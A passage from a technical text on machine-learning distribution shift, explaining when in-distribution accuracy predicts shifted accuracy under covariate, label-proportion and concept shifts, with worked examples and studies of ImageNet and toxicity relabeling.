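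LeJeune and colleagues' experiment with neural networks supports the theory only in part. They trained several architectures to tell even from odd handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset and tested them during training on the harder ARDIS digits. The curves fitted most architectures well, but each architecture needed its own curve. Shifted accuracy also dipped when in-distribution accuracy was around 90%, most severely for ResNet50. They attribute the dip to changes in the features that the networks learn, whereas the theory assumes fixed features.

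Pure covariate shift should therefore preserve the linear trend when the models use similar features and differ mainly in how well they have learned to use them. The shift must also be moderate on the examples that some models get right and others get wrong, and add few new kinds of input. Suppose every kind of input is between 0.6 and 1.4 times as common after the shift as before. Mania and Sra's condition then holds with δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.4 and both ν terms zero, so ordered models with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 stay within 0.04 of a line. A shift that makes photographs of cows on beaches common would exceed this limit if the training data contain almost none.

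*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable. For covariate shift, even a successful check is not enough to predict the trend, because a fixed relation between input and label doesn't determine which examples become more common or which models get them right.

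### A model with two cues

A classifier with two cues, one stable and one spurious, illustrates the effect of differences between models. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each cue is the label plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The classifier predicts the sign of the stable cue plus *w* times the spurious cue, so *w* measures its reliance on the spurious cue.

On training-like data, the total has a mean of (1 + *w*) times the label and a standard deviation of √(1 + *w*²), so the classifier's accuracy is Φ((1 + *w*)/√(1 + *w*²)). If the spurious cue reverses, its mean becomes minus the label and the numerator becomes 1 − *w*. If its mean becomes zero while its noise remains, the numerator becomes 1. The last row of the table represents a classifier that is less well trained but relies on the cues in the same proportion, by adding independent noise of variance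 1 to the total.

| Classifier | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy with the spurious cue reversed | Accuracy with its mean set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| *w* = 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| *w* = 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| *w* = 2 | 91.0% | 32.7% | 67.3% |
| *w* = 0.5, with added noise | 84.1% | 63.1% | 74.8% |

As *w* rises from 0 to 1, in-distribution accuracy rises and shifted accuracy falls, under both removal and reversal. A developer who chose among these three classifiers by in-distribution accuracy would pick *w* = 1, the worst of them after either shift. Teney and colleagues criticize studies that select models this way, because such studies necessarily miss the best models when good shifted performance requires giving up some in-distribution performance.

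If every classifier instead has *w* = 0.5 and they differ only in the amount of added noise, the points lie exactly on a line through the origin, because the noise lowers the probit accuracies on both distributions by the same factor. The line's slope is (1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*) = 1/3 under reversal and 1/(1 + *w*) = 2/3 under removal. In-distribution accuracy then predicts shifted accuracy perfectly, and the best classifier in-distribution is also the best after the shift. Among classifiers with the same *w*, reversal gives a negative slope only if *w* exceeds 1, and removal never gives one.

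The sign of the trend therefore depends on how the models differ as well as on the shift. When the spurious cue is reversed, the trend falls for one group of classifiers and rises for another. Pooling the groups could produce almost any pattern. The classifiers with *w* = 0.5 and *w* = 2 have the same in-distribution accuracy, but after reversal their accuracies are 67.3% and 32.7%. Many such pairs would form a vertical streak on a plot of shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy.

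The example also shows why Miller and colleagues need the shift direction to be independent of the models. Reversal moves the class means along the spurious cue, the direction in which classifiers with different *w* differ, and two dimensions are too few for the effect to average out. This could also be why random color changes during training tightened the Camelyon17 trend, since they probably made the models rely on the stain to a more similar degree.

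Removing the spurious cue can also leave a flat trend, depending on what replaces the cue. If nothing replaces it, not even noise, every classifier without added noise uses only the stable cue and scores 84.1%, whatever its *w*.

### Predictions for the five kinds of shift

Mania and Sra's condition also covers shifts in label proportions. If two equally common classes change to 70% and 30%, every pattern of right and wrong answers becomes 0.6 to 1.4 times as common. The trend for ordered models then still rises and stays close to a line. Models that gain accuracy on one class at the expense of the other aren't ordered, and their trend may weaken or reverse.

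In *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), the class proportions changed differently for each source of the data. Across five runs with different random seeds, in-distribution accuracy on the worst group of examples had no strong correlation with the same measure after the shift, while the size of the shift was a strong predictor. But five runs are very few, and retraining with new seeds may not vary in-distribution accuracy enough to reveal a trend. This probably isn't a pure label-proportion shift either, because the source of an example can become a spurious cue when its link with the label changes.

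Under concept shift, the effect on the trend depends on which labels change. If labels change at random, every model loses accuracy in proportion to its original accuracy, so the trend stays linear with a lower slope. If labels change mostly on examples that only the better models got right, those models can lose their lead.

The table gives the prediction for each kind of shift. "Better" and "worse" models are those with higher and lower in-distribution accuracy.

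| Kind of shift | Trend preserved if | Trend weakened if | Trend inverted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Models use similar features, and the examples that separate them change little in frequency | Some of these examples become much more common than others, or many new kinds of input appear | Examples that only worse models get right come to outnumber those that only better models get right |
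| Label-proportion shift | The proportions change moderately, and better models are better on every class | Models trade accuracy on one class for accuracy on another | The class that grows is one on which better models do worse |
| Concept shift | Few labels change, or they change at random (with a lower slope) | The changes are concentrated on examples that separate the models | The changes mostly affect examples that only better models used to get right |
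| Cue reversal | All models rely on the cue to the same degree, and less than on stable cues (with a lower slope) | Models with equal in-distribution accuracy rely on the cue to different degrees | Better models owe their lead to the cue, or all models rely on it more than on stable cues |
| Cue removal | All models rely on the cue to the same degree (with a lower slope) | Reliance differs between models, or better models owe their lead to a cue that is now blank | Better models owe their lead to the cue, and noise replaces it |

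## Correcting for changed class proportions

If a shift changes only the class proportions, one can calculate a model's shifted accuracy from its in-distribution results. The inputs within each class stay the same, so the model gets the same share of each class right as before. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be its accuracies on two classes, and let Q(1) and Q(2) be the new shares of those classes. Then

shifted accuracy = Q(1) × *r*₁ + Q(2) × *r*₂,

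with one more term for each further class. In-distribution accuracy is the same sum with the old shares, P(1) and P(2). Subtracting one from the other gives

shifted accuracy − in-distribution accuracy = (Q(1) − P(1)) × (*r*₁ − *r*₂).

A model that is equally accurate on both classes keeps its accuracy whatever the new proportions. A model with uneven class accuracies gains if its better class grows and loses if its worse class grows, which can change the order of two models:

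| Model | Accuracy on class 1 | Accuracy on class 2 | Accuracy at 80/20 | Accuracy at 60/40 | Accuracy at 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 88% | 81% | 67% |
| B | 85% | 75% | 83% | 81% | 77% |

Model A leads by 5 points when class 1 makes up 80% of the data and trails by 10 when it makes up 20%. The models tie at 60%, so a developer can choose between them without knowing the exact new proportions, as long as it is clear whether class 1 will make up more or less than 60% of the data.

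Across many models, the trend depends on how the class accuracies vary together. Suppose that each extra point on class 1 comes with *b* extra points on class 2. The models then lie exactly on a line, in raw accuracy, with slope

(Q(1) + *b* × Q(2)) / (P(1) + *b* × P(2)).

If the class accuracies rise together, *b* is positive and so is the slope. For a change from 80/20 to 20/80, the slope is 1 when *b* = 1 and 1.5 when *b* = 2. Between models A and B, accuracy falls 10 points on class 1 and rises 15 points on class 2, so *b* is −1.5 and the slope is −2. If the two class accuracies vary independently and equally widely, the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy is only 0.47.

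The class accuracies may also rise together along a curve, which would bend the trend. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, found such a curve between models' accuracies on the majority and minority subpopulations of a dataset, across model architectures, training settings and training durations. Their groups were subpopulations instead of classes, but overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies in both cases.

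### Trade-offs that come from the threshold

Different thresholds alone can give two models different accuracies on each class. A classifier's threshold is the score above which it assigns an input to class 1. Lowering the threshold raises accuracy on class 1 and lowers accuracy on class 2, but does not change how well the scores separate the classes.

The best threshold depends on the class proportions. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021) credits Saerens and colleagues with the observation that reweighting a classifier's probabilities is optimal when the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Reweighting multiplies the predicted probability of each class by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) uses an example in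 which two equally common classes change to 20% and 80%. The multipliers are 0.4 and 1.6. If a model gave the shrinking class a 70% probability for some input, the new probability is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.48), or 37%, and the predicted label changes. This correction works only if the original probabilities were accurate.

Such an adjustment can undo the reversal between models A and B. If each model's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, using the best threshold for the 20/80 split raises A's accuracy from 67% to 88.0% and B's from 77% to 86.5%. A separates the classes better, and B was ahead only because its original threshold suited the new proportions better. Developers who can reset the thresholds should therefore do so before comparing models, while those who must deploy the models as they are should compare the unadjusted accuracies.

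### Reweighting the results and replotting them

The weighted average also provides a test of whether changed proportions explain a broken trend:

1. Compute each model's accuracy on each class of the in-distribution test set.
2. Average these accuracies using the new class proportions as weights.
3. Plot each model's measured shifted accuracy against its reweighted accuracy.

If only the class proportions changed, the points should fall on the diagonal, apart from sampling error. If they form a line below it, something else has lowered accuracy, but reweighted accuracy still predicts shifted accuracy. If they remain scattered, the other change probably affects some models more than others. Comparing each class's accuracy on the two test sets shows which classes the models lost accuracy on, but not whether the inputs or the labels changed.

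The same calculation divides one model's accuracy drop into two parts. Suppose model A's accuracy on class 2 also falls, from 60% to 52.5%, so that its measured accuracy at 20/80 is 61% instead of 67%. Of the 27-point drop from 88%, the changed proportions account for 21 points and the lower class accuracy for 6. This split depends on which change is applied first. If the lower class accuracy is applied first, at the old proportions, it accounts for only 1.5 points and the changed proportions for 25.5. A breakdown should therefore state which proportions were used to weight the drop in class accuracy.

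Reweighting also magnifies noise when a rare class becomes common. With 1,000 in-distribution examples split 80/20, only 200 belong to class 2. The standard error of model A's accuracy is about 1 point at the original proportions but 2.8 points after reweighting to 20/80. Errors that large can obscure a linear trend among models of similar accuracy, so the test set needs enough examples of every class that may become more common.

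*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) similarly divides the difference in a model's score between two groups of patients. It reweights the classes so that both groups have the same class balance, and attributes the remaining difference to the model's own performance on each group. The study calls the effect of class balance "quite dramatic" on a public subsample of eICU, a database of intensive-care patients. A model can therefore appear to work worse for one group largely because the condition it predicts is more or less common there.

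*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that changed the training data and measured accuracy on an unchanged test set. Changing the class proportions alone moved accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average, while strong noise in the inputs caused a severe loss. The models therefore learned almost equally well from unbalanced data, but the experiment did not measure how much a fixed model's accuracy changes when the proportions change in use.

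Some other methods divide an accuracy drop differently. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts with the standard approach of separating the effect of changed inputs from the effect of changed outcomes for the same input. A change in label proportions alone can contribute to both effects, because it can change both P(*X*) and P(*Y* | *X*). A large effect from changed outcomes can therefore come from a shift that only needs reweighting.

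### Estimating the new proportions from unlabeled data

A developer often has new inputs but no labels for them, so they don't know the new class proportions. Counting the model's predictions for each class gives a biased estimate because the model makes mistakes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, correct for these mistakes with a method called black-box shift estimation. It needs only the model's predictions on the new inputs and its error rates on labeled in-distribution data.

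Suppose a model correctly assigns 90% of class 1 to class 1 (its recall) and wrongly assigns 20% of class 2 to class 1 (its false-positive rate). On the new data, it assigns 41% of inputs to class 1. If the true share of class 1 is *s*, then

0.41 = 0.9 × *s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*),

so *s* = (0.41 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 30%. With more classes, there is one such equation for each predicted label. The error rates form a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model assigns members of each class to each label, and inverting this matrix solves the equations. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in the 1960s.

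The correction can be large for rare classes. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, it classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. If we assume for illustration that its recall is 60% and its false-positive rate is 0.05%, about 8.3% of patients actually have pneumonia.

The method requires that the inputs within each class stay the same, that every class in the new data also occurs in the training data, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The last condition fails if the model can't tell two classes apart. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the first condition the strongest.

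A weak classifier gives imprecise estimates even when all three conditions hold. In the two-class case, any error in the predicted share is divided by the difference between recall and false-positive rate. With 1,000 new inputs, the predicted share of 41% has a standard error of 1.6 points, which becomes 2.2 points in the estimate. If recall were 55% and the false-positive rate 45%, the estimate's standard error would be about 16 points. For more classes, Lipton and colleagues use the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is near zero when the matrix is almost impossible to invert, and suggest choosing the classifier for which it is largest. They also set a class's weight to zero before retraining a model if its estimated share is negative, which can happen when the class is rare in the new data.

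Class proportions are a property of the data, so an estimate from one good classifier can be used for every model in a plot. Repeating the estimate with other classifiers partially checks the assumptions behind it. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error, at least one assumption is probably false. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, since models often make the same mistakes.

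Lipton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On the digits, its error fell faster with more data than that of kernel mean matching, an earlier method that was too slow to run on more than about 8,000 examples. But they created the shifts by resampling the images of each class, which guarantees the method's main assumption, that the distribution of images within each class stays the same. The experiments therefore show that the method works when this assumption holds, but not how often it holds.

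### When the inputs within a class also change

Suppose the true share of class 1 is still 30%, but the new images are blurred and the model's recall on class 1 has fallen from 90% to 70%. The model now assigns 35% of the inputs to class 1, and the formula, which still uses the old recall, estimates the share at 21%. Reweighting the old class accuracies to this estimate predicts an accuracy of 82%, but the real accuracy is 77%. Knowing the true share would not help, because most of the error comes from the outdated class accuracies. The prediction would then be 83%.

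Changes of this sort are common even where only the class proportions seem to have changed. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, give the example of COVID-19, where treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus itself changed along with the share of positive cases. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* tested several methods for estimating class proportions and found that many that handle changed proportions well are not necessarily robust to other shifts. None was robust to every kind of shift in the experiments.

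One possible remedy is to narrow the assumption. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the class proportions change differently for different values of chosen features, such as a patient's age. If influenza spreads among children but not adults, influenza patients as a whole will look different because more of them are children. But the symptoms at each age may still be the same, in which case one can reweight by class and age group together. This fails if the symptoms within an age group change.

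Unlabeled data can sometimes show that more than the class proportions has changed. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) estimate the new proportions and resample their reference images to match. If the features of the two sets no longer differ significantly, they attribute the shift to class proportions alone. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed. They then check whether resampling removed a difference in the model's outputs, which would mean that the proportions changed too.

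The method was tested on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, with shifts created by resampling real images. With 1,000 new images, it correctly identified 95% of the shifts in class proportions alone and 85% of the mixed shifts. It identifies the kind of shift but doesn't estimate the loss of accuracy, and an easily detected change in the images may reduce accuracy only slightly. The method can therefore flag cases where reweighted accuracy may be unreliable, but it can't provide a replacement estimate.

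### Changed proportions combined with other shifts

*RLSbench* is the largest test of what happens when class proportions and inputs change together. Garg and colleagues took 14 datasets that already contained a change in the inputs, such as a later year or a different image style. They resampled the shifted data to change the class proportions by varying amounts. This gave 560 pairs of training and test distributions, across which they trained more than 30,000 models.

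Garg and colleagues mainly studied domain adaptation, in which a model trains on labeled original data and unlabeled new data. Popular methods often helped when the proportions changed little, but most did worse than ordinary training when the proportions changed severely. Their results for ordinary training are more relevant here. They estimated the new proportions with a variant of black-box shift estimation and reweighted the models' predictions to match. The table gives accuracy on some of the datasets, averaged over all the sizes of change in proportions.

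| Dataset | Change in the inputs | Accuracy before reweighting | Accuracy after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring Adults (income from census data) | Later years | 77.4% | 80.0% |
| Civilcomments (toxic comments) | Comments on other articles | 86.8% | 89.1% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Re-created and artificially altered images | 89.1% | 89.4% |
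| Visda | Synthetic images to real ones | 53.4% | 52.1% |
| Officehome | Product images to art, clip art and real-world images | 59.4% | 57.9% |
| DomainNet | Real images to paintings, sketches and clip art | 50.5% | 48.2% |

Reweighting helped when the inputs within each class stayed fairly similar and hurt when their style changed a lot. We would expect this if large changes in the inputs make the estimated class proportions inaccurate. But reweighting also relies on the model's probabilities, which may be inaccurate on sketches or clip art, and we can't tell the two causes apart using accuracy alone.

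Garg and colleagues chose when to stop training in two ways, by in-distribution accuracy and by shifted accuracy, and compared the results. Stopping by shifted accuracy raised it by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, and the gain grew as the class proportions changed more. Some of the gain may be luck, since the checkpoint with the best shifted score may have scored well partly by chance. Even so, the growth in the gain suggests that in-distribution accuracy becomes a worse guide to the best checkpoint as the proportions change more. Garg and colleagues didn't plot shifted against in-distribution accuracy across models, so this is only indirect evidence about the trend.

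On text, the gain was also about 2 points, but it almost disappeared when Garg and colleagues balanced the classes during training and reweighted the predictions. For those datasets, correcting for class proportions seems to have made in-distribution accuracy a reliable way to choose the stopping point again.

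## Checking whether labels follow the same conventions

Two test sets can contain the same kinds of input but follow different rules for labeling them. New annotation guidelines, a different pool of annotators or a different rule for borderline cases can change the label of an identical input. If each input may have only one label, annotators also need a convention for choosing among several right answers. A change in any of these conventions is a concept shift, even if the things the inputs describe haven't changed. Its effect on the accuracy trend depends mainly on whether the changed labels are spread evenly over the inputs or concentrated on a few kinds.

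### Labels flipped at random

Suppose there are two classes, and the annotators of the shifted set flip a share *e* of the labels at random. A model with accuracy *a* under the old labels is still right on the unflipped items it got right before, which make up (1 − *e*)*a* of the set. It is now also right on the flipped items it used to get wrong, which make up *e*(1 − *a*). Therefore

shifted accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *a*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*.

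With *e* = 0.1, models with in-distribution accuracies of 80% and 90% have shifted accuracies of 74% and 82%. The models keep their order and lie on an exact line in raw accuracy, but the slope falls from 1 to 0.8. On the probit scale the line bends at the top, since even a perfect model scores only 90%. With many classes, a random new label almost never matches a model's wrong answer, so shifted accuracy is close to (1 − *e*)*a*, or 72% and 81% in this example.

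In-distribution labels contain errors too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimate in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. If the flip rates are *e*₁ in-distribution and *e*₂ after the shift, the slope is (1 − 2*e*₂)/(1 − 2*e*₁). Equal rates leave the slope at 1, and rates of 5% and 10% lower it to 0.89. Random flips therefore do little harm to the prediction, though they shrink the differences between models and make them harder to distinguish from sampling error.

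### Disagreement concentrated on some inputs

Annotators disagree most about ambiguous items, and some models can learn the old annotators' habits on those items more closely than others. In the table, 20% of the items are ambiguous, and both changes flip one label in ten.

| Model | Accuracy on clear items | Accuracy on ambiguous items | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, 10% of all labels flipped | Accuracy, half of ambiguous labels flipped |
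|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| B | 92% | 60% | 85.6% | 78.5% | 83.6% |

Model A scores higher than model B overall because it does better on the ambiguous items. When new annotators label half of these items the other way, both models score 50% on them, and model B then scores higher overall because it does better on the clear items.

Disagreements can also run mostly in one direction. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used a language model to relabel HateBench, a set of texts that people had marked as hate or non-hate. The new labels matched 86.4% of the old ones. The model changed 748 labels from non-hate to hate but only 270 from hate to non-hate. Based on its precision and recall, it changed the labels of about 18% of the non-hate texts and 7% of the hate texts.

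Such a change favors detectors that flag more texts. Suppose two detectors both have 85% accuracy on a balanced test set. The first is right on 80% of hate and 90% of non-hate, and the second is right on 90% of hate and 80% of non-hate. If labels change at the HateBench rates, at random within each class, the first scores 75.7% and the second 76.8%. The gap is only 1.1 points, but it could reorder models that were within a point of each other.

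### ImageNet images with several right labels

Each ImageNet image has one original label, usually taken from the search query that found the photograph. A picture labeled "desk" may also show a monitor and a keyboard, so a model that correctly answers "monitor" is marked wrong. Several teams have relabeled the same images, and their results isolate the effect of the labeling convention because the inputs do not change.

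Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected candidate labels from six models and asked five people per image which ones applied. They skipped this step for images on which all the models agreed with the original label. A prediction counts as correct if it matches any accepted label. Among the weaker half of the models they tested, each additional point of accuracy on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones, but among the stronger half it corresponded to only 0.51.

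Raw accuracy normally flattens somewhat as both scores approach 100%, but Beyer and colleagues also have more direct evidence that strong models learned ImageNet's labeling habits. They calculated the score of an ideal model that picks one of an image's valid labels at random. For "desktop computer" it would match the original label only 29.9% of the time, because most of these images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student, one of the best models then available, matched it 71.1% of the time, so it must have learned something about which object the original label tends to name. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) similarly found that for nearly a third of images with several objects, the original label was not the object people judged to be the main one, yet models still predicted that label with high accuracy.

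The learned habits barely changed the ranking of earlier models. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had trained labelers assign every valid label to about 40,000 images from ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Three of the labelers reviewed 182,597 distinct predictions by 72 models published from 2012 to 2018. Counting every valid label raised a model's ImageNet accuracy by a median of 8.9 points, but the new accuracies were an almost perfectly linear function of the old ones, and few models changed rank. This is compatible with the flattening that Beyer and colleagues found, because the stronger half of their models included newer ones such as Noisy Student. Shankar and colleagues warn that the close relation might not last.

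New labels can also become outdated. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the predictions by a few top models that were still counted as mistakes on a version of ImageNet that already allowed several labels per image. It found that nearly half were correct and that earlier annotators had missed some valid labels.

The most complete relabeling so far is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images had more than one valid label. The table gives the accuracy of ten models on the 48,114 images with at least one valid label. The last column covers 2,763 of these images, whose only valid label contradicts the original.

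| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | New labels, contradicted images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| EffNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.8% | 90.5% | 36.3% |
| EffNetV2 | Supervised | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | Vision-language | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.5% | 87.7% | 35.9% |
| SigLIP2 | Vision-language | 85.8% | 88.4% | 43.0% |
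| SigLIP | Vision-language | 84.9% | 87.9% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5% | 74.9% | 45.9% |

Of the 45 pairs of models, 41 keep their order under the new labels, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.82. In all four pairs that swap, a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, overtakes a supervised one. On the contradicted images, accuracy on the new labels is negatively correlated with accuracy on the original ones (−0.82). A model that predicts the original label for one of these images is wrong under the new labels, so the models that learned ImageNet's labels best tend to do worst.

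But the new labels may also favor some of the models. Annotators saw suggestions from a vision-language model and later from multimodal language models. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions may have influenced the labels, even though annotators did not know which model had made them. Part of the gain for models of these types may therefore come from labels biased toward their answers.

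### Selection bias in ImageNet-V2

A new test set can apply a different standard even when its creators try to copy the old one. The ImageNet-V2 paper measured each image's selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that the image shows its label. It then chose new photographs whose measured frequencies matched those of ImageNet. Models still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new set.

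*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this drop to noise in the matching. Because only about ten workers judged each image, a doubtful photograph could get a high measured frequency by luck. The pool of new candidates from the photo site Flickr probably contained many doubtful photographs, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. A new image was therefore likely to have a lower true frequency than an ImageNet image with the same measured frequency.

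A simple model shows how large the effect can be. If the true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the candidate pool and Beta(α + 1, β) in ImageNet, matching with *n* workers per image produces a new set in which a share *n*/(*n* + α + β) resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2, the share that resembles ImageNet is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty.

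Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The average frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. Adjusting for this difference shrank the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The trend was linear before and after the adjustment, but its slope in raw accuracy fell from 1.13 to 1.01. The bias therefore lowered measured accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and may have made the trend steeper, but in-distribution accuracy still predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy well.

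Engstrom and colleagues could not measure another possible bias. If annotators' criteria changed between the two projects, ImageNet's images have met both the old and new criteria, while ImageNet-V2's images have met only the new ones.

Labeling differences probably don't explain the whole drop. When Shankar and colleagues accepted any valid label as correct, models still lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNet-V2, while five trained people's scores differed by less than 1 point between the two sets. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, report that the drop shrinks substantially across 315 models when each model can give as many answers as the image has valid labels. Their measure scores how highly a model ranks all the objects in an image, so their result doesn't contradict the drop found when each model gives one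 answer.

Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images have wrong labels. They looked at images on which two very different models gave the same answer. That answer disagreed with the new labels for 4.7% of such images in ImageNet, and with the existing labels for 11.2% in ImageNet-V2. They attribute the difference to wrong labels in ImageNet-V2. This assumes that the two models are as accurate on ImageNet-V2 as on ImageNet, which is doubtful because all of the models Shankar and colleagues tested were less accurate on ImageNet-V2.

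### Toxicity datasets scored across one another

Conventions differ more for subjective labels such as toxicity and hate speech. The five main datasets in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) range from news comments to gaming chats, and each has its own working definition of toxicity. *DefVerify* (2024) cites earlier findings that different definitions of hate speech can lead to different labels for similar texts. *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (Jin, Wanner and colleagues, 2023) says that the performance of models trained under different definitions cannot be compared.

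Even so, model rankings can carry over from one dataset to another. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect toxic posts from the Civil Comments platform, then tested them on three other datasets: tweets with explicit or implied hate, machine-written statements about minority groups, and comments altered by automated attacks. For most of these datasets, shifted accuracy rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy, with a slope below 1.

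Random label disagreement would produce a slope below 1, but harder texts could too, and both the texts and the labeling conventions changed in this experiment. The models also differed mainly in size and amount of training, which makes a straight line more likely. Moderation models trained under different definitions of toxicity would be a harder test, because they would disagree about the same borderline comments as annotators do.

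A stable ranking also doesn't mean that accuracy stays high. *Empirical Evaluation of Public HateSpeech Datasets* (2024) trained a classifier on one dataset at a time. For six of the ten datasets, the classifier reached a weighted F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81 to 0.93 when tested on the dataset it was trained on. Its performance on the nine datasets it hadn't been trained on depended on the training dataset. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* concludes that researchers have severely overestimated how well existing models work on new data.

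### Relabeling a sample of both test sets

To separate a change in convention from a change in the inputs, one can have the same people label items from both sets:

1. Draw a random sample from each test set, mix the two samples, and hide each item's source and existing label.
2. Have at least three annotators label every item under one written guideline that lets them accept several labels.
3. For each test set, calculate how often the annotators agree with one another and how often their majority label matches the existing one.
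4. Score every model on the sampled items with the existing labels and again with the new ones, and compare the two trends.
5. Recompute the trend using only the items on which all annotators agree.

The same annotators should label both samples, because a different pool can give very different answers about the same kind of image. The ImageNet-V2 study measured an average selection frequency of 71% for ImageNet images. Engstrom and colleagues measured 85% with the same task and suspect the difference came from better pay, screening of workers and a different mix of images.

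Suppose the new labels match 95% of the existing labels in the in-distribution sample and 85% in the shifted one, with 500 items in each sample. The standard error of this 10-point difference is 1.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Either the conventions differ or the shifted set contains more labeling mistakes. A difference in convention is more likely if most of the disagreements run in one direction or fall on one kind of input.

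Raw agreement between annotators can be misleading when one class is rare. If two annotators each call 10% of comments toxic, they would agree on 82% of comments by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. Here, 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.08/0.18 = 0.44, but it would give 0.8 if both annotators used the two classes equally often.

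Annotators often find gaps in the guideline as they work. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labeled posts from the social network Bluesky and disagreed on 31 posts in a random subset. They settled 21 by discussion, refined the guideline and left the other 10 to a third annotator. Volkov and colleagues also had to revise their guidelines partway through, and their annotators are now rechecking images they had already labeled. A pilot round on items outside the sample would catch some of these gaps early.

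Annotators should also review their disagreements, because some come from slips or equally valid answers. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, annotators chose exactly the same answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked where more than one answer was right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but reasonable readings of a comment.

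A language model can label the sample cheaply, but it applies its own convention. Volkov and colleagues cite a case study of difficult images on which GPT-4o and trained annotators disagreed. On review, the annotators accepted about half of the model's answers and rejected the rest. Volkov and colleagues also warn that when a model labels a benchmark for other models, the scores may measure similarity to the labeling model. People should therefore label at least part of the sample without seeing any model's answers.

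The two trends in step 4 should use the same items. An accuracy of 85% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a fresh sample could change the fit by itself. If the points move closer to a line under the new labels, differences in labeling probably caused much of the scatter. If they stay scattered, the cause is probably something else, such as a change in the inputs.

The trend on items that annotators agree about applies only to clear cases. In the Bluesky data, annotators agreed on every post in the safe subset but disagreed on 163 posts in the moderated subset. Dropping disputed items can therefore remove many of the posts that a moderation model is meant to judge, so researchers should report the share of items dropped along with the result.

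Which trend to rely on depends on the labeling convention the model's users will apply. If the existing labels on the shifted set were assigned carelessly, the trend under the new labels is the better guide. But if users apply the shifted set's convention, any reordering of models under that convention is real, and developers should compare models on labels that follow it.

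## Checking whether the same inputs now have different outcomes

Concept shift can also occur when the labeling rules stay the same. In tables of records, such as census or hospital data, the label is usually an outcome, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Two people with identical records can have different outcomes because the table leaves out something that affects the outcome. If this missing factor is more common in one place than another, the same record has a different probability of each outcome in the two places.

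### How a missing variable reorders models

Write *C* for the missing variable. The relation between a record *X* and its outcome *Y* is then an average over the values of *C*:

P(*Y* | *X*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *C* = *c*) × P(*C* = *c* | *X*).

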